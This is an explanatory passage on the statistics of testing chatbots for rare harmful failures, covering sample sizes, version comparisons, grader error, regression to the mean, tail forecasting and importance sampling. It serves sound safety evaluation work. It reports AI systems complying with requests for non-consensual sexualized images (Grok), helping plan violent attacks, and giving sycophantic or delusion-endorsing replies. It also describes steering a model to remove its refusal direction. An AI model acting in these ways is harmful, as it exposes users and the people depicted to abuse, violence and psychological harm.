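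The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures where a test lies between these extremes, and is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If each scenario is run m times, the effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 300 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is about 61, so the 30,000 conversations are worth about 490 independent ones. More repeats of each scenario would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of trials per item can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

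Values of ρ around 0.2 occur in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found a ρ of 0.171, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The audit treated the responses as independent and reports that its confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow as a result. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name particular people, 2,400 responses to 120 prompts were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

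None of these outcomes was rare, so a tester can't assume the same values apply to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Nor can the tester estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every scenario gave the same result. The cautious choice is to assume the worst case for ρ and count scenarios instead of conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, similarly counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting responses separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

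Published results can leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters most to users, can't be calculated.

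Repeating a scenario is still useful for measuring its elicitation probability, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* recommends. To test a claim about use in general, though, a tester who can run 30,000 conversations should spread them over as many different scenarios as possible. Rewordings of a few templates don't count as different scenarios, since they may all succeed or fail together. Zhao adds that the service itself can link conversations, for example through shared stored data or routing.

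### The limits of testing alone

The same arithmetic applies to aviation software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing a single failure would therefore take an average of over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

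Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

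The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million inputs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A chatbot vendor also assumes independence if it multiplies the model's failure rate by the share of failures that its filter misses. An unusual wording that gets dangerous advice out of the model may also get it past the filter.

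In a 1993 article in Communications of the ACM, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with prior beliefs. If the test is the only evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again. The medicines chatbot handles 30,000 conversations in a little over seven hours, so by this reasoning, after a clean test of that size, there is only about an even chance that the next seven hours of real use will be clean.

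Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a tester can run many conversations at once and doesn't have to wait for real users. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that very low failure rates can be measured in systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. They also warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, as is the case with medical advice. Testing is feasible for a failure limit of 1 in 10,000. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion conversations without a failure, unless the tester could use a method that estimates rare events from fewer samples.

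The main reply to these limits is that testing is seldom the only evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when no failures have occurred, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" about using it. Such knowledge is hard to turn into numbers without exaggerating it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

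A simple version of the method shows how much prior evidence can reduce the testing needed. Suppose experts have examined the repair to the medicines chatbot and are 90% sure that it made the failure too rare for any practical test to show. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, because a chatbot over the limit is most likely to pass the test at that rate. Even so, about 7,500 conversations without a failure would make the experts 95% sure that the rate is below the limit. If they started out 80% sure, they would need about 15,600, and if only 50% sure, about 29,400, almost as many as the rule of three requires.

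The saving depends on the 90% being justified. A vendor might justify it by showing experimentally that it has removed the cause, but its confidence in its own repair is poor evidence. The method also does not make up for related trials. Salako and Zhao warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

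### Refuting a claim takes far less

If the medicines chatbot failed at the vendor's promised limit of once in 10,000 conversations, 100 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of containing a failure. One dangerous answer among them is therefore strong evidence against the vendor's claim, but a test this small would usually have found no failures even before the repair. With 3,000 random conversations, the tester would see two or more failures 80% of the time if the repair had changed nothing, but less than 4% of the time if the chatbot met the promised limit.

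This reasoning works only if the number of trials is known. If 100 people each hold 100 conversations with a chatbot that meets the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see a failure, and that conversation is the one that will appear online. A screenshot of a failure is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate unless one knows how many conversations without a failure went unreported.

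Reporters kept count when they retested Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On January 14, 2026, after weeks of outrage over sexualized images of women and children, Musk's social network X announced new restrictions. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes how nine of the agency's journalists tested them. The journalists uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented.

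The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round of tests, from January 14 to 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

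xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same reply: "Legacy Media Lies." Neither company answered its detailed questions or said whether anything had changed between the two rounds. The share of successful prompts fell from 82% to 67%, and Reuters could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With so few prompts, chance is a reasonable explanation, and showing a real fall would have taken a larger test. But 29 images out of 43 attempts, two weeks after the announcement, leave no doubt that Grok would still make them.

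Whether the retest refutes X's claim depends on what X had promised. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) stated a broad version of the claim in its headline, and the reporters' results plainly contradict it. The company's own statement, which DW quotes, was narrower. It said that X had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Gizmodo noted at the time that the rules differed between tagging that account in a post and using the separate Grok tab. Reuters found that the public account was producing far fewer such images than before, so the restrictions may have worked where X said they applied.

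## Showing that the failure rate fell

Reuters tested Grok with 55 prompts in the first round and 43 in the second. It would have needed about 140 in each round to have a good chance of detecting a real fall in compliance from 82% to 67%. Detecting a drop in a rare failure takes far larger tests, because almost every conversation shows no failure in either version.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

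To compare two versions of a chatbot, a tester assumes that both have the same failure rate and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. At the conventional 5% level, the tester concludes that the rate changed only if the p-value is below 5%. Power is the probability of reaching this conclusion when the rates really do differ by a given amount. Most planners aim for 80% power.

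If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, the number of independent conversations needed with each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table applies the formula to a chatbot that failed once in 1,000 conversations before its repair.

| New failure rate | Reduction | Conversations per version | Expected failures, old and new |
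|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10,600 | 11 and 1 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 80% | 14,700 | 15 and 3 |
| 3.5 in 10,000 | 65% | 25,100 | 25 and 9 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 50% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 8 in 10,000 | 20% | 353,000 | 353 and 282 |

If the old rate had been 1 in 10,000, every test would need about ten times as many conversations.

Showing that the failure rate fell takes fewer conversations than measuring how far it fell. Suppose the medicines chatbot fails 10 times in 10,600 conversations before the repair and once in 10,600 after it. The difference easily passes the test, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to over 99%. The tester has shown that the rate fell, but not that it fell tenfold. To show that the new rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester still needs about 30,000 conversations with the new version without a failure.

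A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the repair did nothing. Anyone claiming that two versions are equally bad has to choose a margin and show that the difference lies within it. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI math tutors, did this with 530 dialogues per condition and a margin of five percentage points. Two conditions that differed by 0.6 points counted as equivalent, but two that differed by 2.1 points could not be shown to be equivalent, because the true difference could have been as large as 6.2 points. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a useful margin would be a small fraction of one percentage point.

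### When the counts are small

The formula assumes that the number of failures roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor description when a version is likely to fail once or not at all. Suppose a tester holds 5,000 conversations with each version and sees four failures in the old one and none in the new. The usual approximate test gives a p-value of 4.6%, which suggests the repair worked, but an exact test gives 12.5%. If the repair did nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either version, so all four would come from the same version one time in eight.

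Under the exact test, a new version with no failures counts as better only if the old version failed at least six times. A tester should therefore use the exact test whenever either count is below ten. This barely changes the planned sample size. With 10,600 conversations per version, the exact test has about 79% power to detect the tenfold fall, and reaching 80% takes about 11,000.

The choice of test can matter in large samples too. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two language models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%, on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold. Either result is weak evidence of a difference. The benchmark would have needed about twice as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

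### Running both versions on the same inputs

In a paired design, the tester gives both versions the same inputs. This ensures that a difference in failure rates doesn't come from a difference in the questions. It also changes the test. An input on which both versions fail, or both succeed, doesn't help show which is better, so the tester counts only the inputs on which they disagree. If the old version alone failed on b inputs and the new version alone on c, the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Lost in the Request* (2026) gives in a study of email assistants, is:

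p-value = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summing i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from b + c. Suppose both versions of the medicines chatbot answer the same 20,000 scenarios. The old one alone fails on 18, the new one alone on 4, and both fail on 2. The p-value is 0.4%, so the repair had some effect. But the new version still failed six times, and a chatbot at the vendor's promised limit of 1 in 10,000 would fail at least six times in less than 2% of such tests, so the same test is evidence against the vendor's claim about the limit.

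*Lost in the Request* explains why an exact test suits this design. Across 114 comparisons on one of its datasets, the median number of disagreements was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than 10. The bootstrap, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed data, can make a handful of disagreements in the same direction look more conclusive than they are.

Pairing can also reduce the number of inputs needed. Across 40 comparisons of open models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. The reduction is large when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about systems that answer questions about videos. A 3.0-point gain between two systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than a 3.5-point gain between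 two that often did.

When failures are rare, how much pairing reduces the number of inputs needed depends on what triggers the failures. If every conversation has the same small chance of failure, the two versions will almost never fail on the same input, and pairing doesn't reduce the number. If certain wordings trigger the failure nearly every time, and the new version fails only where the old one did, detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 15,700 inputs instead of 47,000. For the tenfold fall, even this best case only reduces the number from 10,600 to about 8,700, because the new version has so few failures that could overlap with the old one's.

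Related inputs can cancel the reduction in sample size. In Kotawala's analysis, most of the gap between one pair of models came from a few subjects. Accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to tell them apart from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contained. A repair that improved the medicines chatbot's advice only on blood thinners would cause the same problem.

### Fixing the plan in advance

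*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested whether an added safety layer made chatbots respond better to users at risk. It set its sample size in advance, at a minimum of 197 conversations per model, run with and without the layer. The smallest effect it aimed to detect was equivalent to a change from 50% to 60%. On the scale it used, even a fall from 1 in 1,000 to zero would be a smaller effect than that, so a test of this size suits only common failures.

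The number may also be too low to detect the effect it was chosen for, although the study calls its approach conservative. Two separate groups would need about 392 conversations each to detect the same effect. By Kotawala's formula, pairing halves that to about 197 only if the results with and without the layer have a correlation of about 0.5. Kotawala found that three of five common power formulas and tools lead users to half the correct number if they adjust the output for pairing in the obvious way.

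The plan should also say when the test ends. A tester who checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5% has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The test must therefore run to its planned size, use stricter thresholds at each check, or use a method that allows stopping at any time but needs more data. In Kotawala's analysis of a 12,032-question benchmark, such a method needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a test of fixed size, and one gap with an ordinary p-value of 0.006% was no longer conclusive under it.

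Vendors can run into a similar problem without stopping a test early. Suppose a vendor tries ten candidate repairs, none of which works, and runs a separate comparison on each. Each repair has up to a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, so the chance that at least one does is up to 22%. If the vendor publishes only the significant result, readers can't see the problem. The remedy is to test the chosen repair again on new conversations and publish the second result.

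### Inputs chosen because they failed

The most natural check of a fix, rerunning the inputs that caused failures on the new version, shows an apparent improvement even if the vendor changed nothing. An input can fail because it is dangerous or because the model's randomly sampled wording happened to be bad. Choosing inputs that failed selects for this bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the second run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

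Suppose the medicines chatbot fails about 100 times a day, across 100,000 conversations. Ten of those failures come from inputs that trigger dangerous advice every time. The other 90 come from ordinary inputs, each with slightly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The vendor saves all 100 inputs and reruns them on the same unrepaired chatbot. The ten dangerous inputs fail again, and the other 90 almost certainly don't. Failures appear to have dropped by 90%, which is the improvement the vendor claims.

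If each input has a probability q of eliciting the behavior, the share of failed inputs that will fail again is the average of q² divided by the average of q. This equals 100% only if every input fails either always or never. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt 100 times at each of several temperature settings and found average failure rates from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. If every prompt had the same 5.5% failure rate, about one in 18 of those that failed once would fail on the next try. Rates varied substantially between prompts, so the real share would be higher, but most likely well below 100%.

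*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the drop can be. The researchers replayed excerpts of real chats from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had each model write its own replies. For each harmful behavior, they looked for excerpts where it was especially frequent, usually starting with the top 10%, and then checked by hand that it was there. The original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of cases, compared with 50.3% when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts. Sycophancy fell from 62.2% to 35.5%, and replies that facilitated harm fell from 11.7% to 6.7%.

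The rerun, which used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and not a repaired successor, produced 42% fewer delusional replies than the original transcripts contained. Moore and colleagues say they expected the difference because they had selected harmful conversations. Anyone who treated the transcripts as the "before" and the rerun as the "after" would mistake this difference for an improvement in the model.

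Selection may not be the whole explanation. Only about 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, while 26% came from unidentified models and most of the rest from GPT-5 versions. This mixture can't explain the whole gap. Assuming the delusional excerpts had the same mix, GPT-4o's original rate would still have been about 78% even if every reply from the other models was delusional. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the original chatbots may have had system prompts, memories or earlier context that the rerun lacked, or may have used other versions of GPT-4o. Their data can't separate these causes from selection, so the 36-point gap can't be attributed to regression to the mean alone.

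The remedy is to rerun the old version too. GPT-5.4, a later model, gave delusional replies in 15.6% of cases. That is about 71 points lower than in the original transcripts, but only 34.7 points lower than in the rerun of GPT-4o (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6). Using the rerun as the baseline removes about half of the apparent improvement, but the rest is large and well supported. The evidence is much weaker for replies that facilitated harm, which fell by 6.2 points (interval 0 to 15.2), based on eight people's chats. Moore and colleagues estimate that rerunning and grading GPT-4o on the whole set cost only about $100.

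Rerunning the old version removes the effect of luck, but the comparison is still biased because the inputs were collected from the old version's failures. Suppose the old medicines chatbot always failed on questions about blood thinners and the new one always fails on questions about antidepressants. The new one would get a perfect score on the saved inputs, although it could be just as dangerous overall. The tester can avoid this bias with fresh inputs, chosen without regard to how either version answers them. Rare failures require the large numbers of fresh inputs given in the table, so a sensible plan uses the saved failures to check whether the repair works on known problems and the fresh inputs to check whether the overall rate fell.

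### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read tens of thousands of conversations closely, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 safe replies. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million replies will contain 100 failures, of which the grader catches 90. It will also flag about 1,000 safe replies, so only about 8% of its flags will be real failures.

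Such a grader can make a successful repair hard to detect. It would have flagged about 1,900 replies per million when the true failure rate was 1 in 1,000, and it flags about 1,090 now that the rate is 1 in 10,000. A 90% reduction in failures therefore looks like a 43% reduction. A tester would need about 36,000 conversations with each version to detect the change from the raw flags, compared with 10,600 if the grader made no errors.

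If the grader's error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. But the result depends on the difference between two similar numbers. If the false-flag rate were 0.9 in 1,000 instead of 1, the corrected failure rate would be about twice as high. If it were 1.1 in 1,000, the corrected rate would be below zero. To estimate the false-flag rate to within 10%, human experts would have to label nearly 400,000 safe replies.

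Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. They estimate the error rates from replies that both people and the grader have labeled. In one of their examples, with a much less accurate grader, about 200 labeled replies are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful when failures are common, but it couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

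When failures are rare, it is easier to have people check every flag. The grader that catches 90% of failures would produce only about 33 flags in 30,000 conversations. Checking them all removes the false alarms, so the tester only has to correct for missed failures. To do this, the tester measures the grader's catch rate on replies known to be dangerous, then divides the number of confirmed failures by that rate. If the known examples are more blatant than the failures in real use, the measured catch rate will be too high.

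Comparing two versions adds another difficulty, because the grader may not judge both equally well. A repaired chatbot might give the same dangerous advice in a more cautious tone, and the grader might miss it more often. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how well graders recognized correct answers. Each grader's score was its catch rate minus its false-flag rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one case, applying the same correction for grader error to two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A tester should therefore measure the grader's errors separately on each version.

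Moore and colleagues report that their grading method agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In a related comparison, GPT-5.1, the model that graded the replies, had 79.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.509. OpenAI's clinicians didn't always agree with each other on such questions either. A grader that is wrong about one time in five can still reveal a 35-point difference if its errors are similar for both models. But it can't reliably detect small differences between very low rates, such as the 0.7% of replies in which GPT-5.4 seemed to facilitate violence.

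### When the criterion changes

A vendor can also make a harmful behavior look fixed by changing what counts as a failure. *MisconceptDialogue* scored the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues by two criteria, a strict match and a language model's judgment. The tutor failed the strict match but passed the model's judgment in 949 dialogues, and the reverse happened in 67. The success rate was therefore 39 percentage points higher under the model's judgment.

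The change can be subtler than that. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge records of AI agents' actions against written safety policies. They compared strict policies with lenient ones that covered the same risks in softer terms, such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". Switching to the lenient policy reversed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The proportion would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

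These reversals at least show that the graders were following the policy. More worryingly, verdicts also changed when the researchers reworded a policy in ways that human annotators confirmed had kept its meaning. One such rewording reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from asking the same question again. A newer and larger grader, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess. But a vendor that tidies the wording of its criterion and upgrades its grader between two reports has made two changes that could each shift the measured failure rate.

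A vendor with good reason to improve its criterion can keep the comparison fair by saving the old version's replies and regrading them under the new criterion. Ideally, the grader sees replies from both versions in random order, without knowing which version produced each.

### When the version changes before the results are out

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a study of whether chatbots would help plan violent attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged the user 76% of the time.

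The tests were about three months old when the study appeared. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to "fix the issue identified", and Google and OpenAI said that they had since introduced new models. The companies suggested that the results no longer apply, without disputing them. That may be true, but a new model is not evidence of a lower failure rate. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's rate of delusional replies was 18 percentage points higher than that of the older GPT-4 Turbo.

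Repeating the study on the new models would have tested the vendors' reply. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that the study covered 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot. If the responses were independent, collecting 72 from a new version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 75% to about 53%. Responses to the same scenario are probably related, so the fall would have to be larger to be detected as reliably. The test would still be small and quick because these failures were common. It would also largely avoid regression to the mean, as long as the researchers reran every prompt and not just the ones that had produced harmful answers.

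This kind of follow-up is much harder when failures are rare. A tester who can hold 500 conversations a day needs about three weeks to reach 10,600 with one version, and the vendor may change the product in the meantime. If the tester examines the old version one month and the new one the next, the comparison will also reflect anything else that changed between the two months. While both versions are available, the tester should alternate between them every day and record the date and exact version of each conversation. Developer interfaces often offer models with a date in their names, as in Moore and colleagues' study, but using one keeps only the model constant, and the filters, memory and system prompt around it can still change.

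Outsiders usually can't run the old version once the vendor has retired it. The tester can then use saved replies from that version as the baseline and grade them alongside the new ones. This works only if the tester also kept the conversations without failures, because a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone.

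## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations without a failure, by the rule of three. Few people outside a vendor could run and grade that many. Since 2025, researchers have published several ways to estimate such rates from far fewer samples. Some extrapolate from the inputs that came closest to failing. Others deliberately make failures more likely during testing, then correct the estimate to account for this.

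### The average question and the worst question

The failure rate in ordinary use is the average elicitation probability of the questions people ask. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every question has a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behavior, or that 1 in 10,000 questions uses a wording that elicits it every time.

If a few wordings produce dangerous advice every time, anyone who happens to use one will get that advice, and anyone who discovers one can pass it on. Such a failure is also easier to repair, because the vendor only has to deal with those wordings.

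Anthropic defines three measures that separate these cases. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n questions. The behavior frequency is the share of questions whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when users ask each of the n questions once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

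A claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations is about the average failure rate, so a low worst-query risk would support the claim, but a high one wouldn't refute it.

### Forecasting from the ten worst questions

In February 2025, Anthropic published a method for predicting the worst-query risk of a large deployment from a small test:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test question, by asking it many times or by calculating it from the model's token probabilities.
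2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the fraction of test questions that score at least ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer questions reach the higher scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions in the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

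The forecast for the worst of n questions is then:

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)), where ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in 100,000, and the eight between them fall on the line joining the two. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 11.5 for the worst 1 in 100 questions to 9.2 for the worst 1 in 1,000, a factor of 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 again gives 7.4 for the worst of 10,000 questions, or a probability of about 1 in 1,600. Multiplying twice more gives a forecast of about 1 in 110 for the worst of a million.

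The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Anthropic assumes that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. It supports this assumption with an analogy to how models improve with training and with the fit to its data.

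Anthropic ran its experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. These models are now outdated, so the results matter only as a record of how well the method forecasts. Another model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of the tests, the failure was one fixed sentence of harmful information, because the exact probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated from token probabilities without sampling. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

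The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which makes a model look safer than it is. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been off by a typical factor of more than 2,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

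In a smaller experiment that was closer to real testing, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each question and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The choice of curve greatly affects the accuracy of the forecast. Anthropic also fitted an ordinary bell curve to the scores of all the test questions, and used both methods to forecast how many questions would exceed a threshold that no test question had reached. With 1,000 test questions, the ten-score method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of about 11,000. The scores of most questions are evidently a poor guide to the scores of the worst ones.

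With only ten scores, the line can also change noticeably from one random set of test questions to another, and the method gives no margin of error for its forecasts. Anthropic tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, always with questions from the same source. A forecast for billions of real conversations would go well beyond that evidence.

Angell and colleagues later tried a related forecast on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test because the second group was only about twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every question in both.

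To check the medicines chatbot against the promised limit of 1 in 10,000, forecasting by asking 1,000 questions 100 times each would take 100,000 conversations, over three times as many as the direct test. At the promised rate, those conversations would produce only about ten failures, which may be too few to score even ten questions. Forecasting is more useful to a tester who has token probabilities, or who wants to know about deployments far larger than any feasible test.

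### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

In importance sampling, the tester collects answers from a second model that fails much more often, then corrects for the difference. Each answer gets a weight, which is the original model's probability of writing exactly that answer divided by the second model's probability of writing it. With k answers, the estimate is:

estimated elicitation probability = (sum of the weights of the failures) / k

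Suppose a question about two medicines has two possible dangerous answers. The original chatbot gives answer A with a probability of 0.008% and answer B with a probability of 0.002%, so its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. An unsafe version gives each of them 20% of the time. Each answer's weight is its original probability divided by its probability in the unsafe version, so A has a weight of 0.00008/0.2, or 0.0004, and B has a weight of 0.0001. If 100 samples from the unsafe version contain 20 of each, the weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, which matches the original chatbot's elicitation probability. Sampling the original chatbot directly would take about 400,000 answers to be as precise.

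The method is much less reliable if the unsafe version rarely gives the dangerous answer that the original gives most often. Suppose there is a third dangerous answer, C, which the original gives 0.03% of the time and the unsafe version gives only 0.1% of the time. The true elicitation probability is now 4 in 10,000. About nine times out of ten, 100 samples from the unsafe version will not include C, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000. If C appears once, its weight of 0.3 raises the estimate to about 31 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are far from the true value, and a tester who gets the low estimate can't tell from the samples that C is missing.

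Grading errors also distort the estimate more than they do in direct sampling. In the example with only A and B, a typical safe answer has a weight of about 1.7. If the grader wrongly flags one such answer, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 1.7%.

Angell and colleagues built their unsafe versions by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They recorded this activity for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it made the model comply more often. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they could blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe version for the first few tokens and let the original finish. A program chose the settings using 10% of the questions. The weights varied more as the unsafe version moved further from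 the original, so the most unsafe version was not the best.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per question generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. The advantage was greatest where the behavior was rarest.

A saving of that size matters because it took more than three million answers to run the experiment in which the share of questions with at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74%. The experiment also showed how a small test can rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave a harmful most-likely answer to 1.6% of the questions. With repeated sampling, Llama looked safer at first, but after about 1,000 tries per question Qwen did, and at 10,000 tries Qwen's share was only 64%.

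Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only for questions that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 direct tries. This excluded 26% of the questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Some of the reported estimates, such as five in a trillion for one question to Phi-4, are far too low to check this way, and nothing else in the experiments confirms them. The experiments also covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

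A vendor could use this method to check whether a reported case is gone. Rerunning a question 300 times without a failure only shows that the question's elicitation probability is below 1%. With several hundred weighted samples, the vendor could tell whether the repair had brought it down to 1 in 10,000. The result would apply only to that wording of the question.

### Putting more samples where answers go wrong

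Splitting methods don't need a second model. They start many samples, see which ones are heading toward failure, and continue those in several copies.

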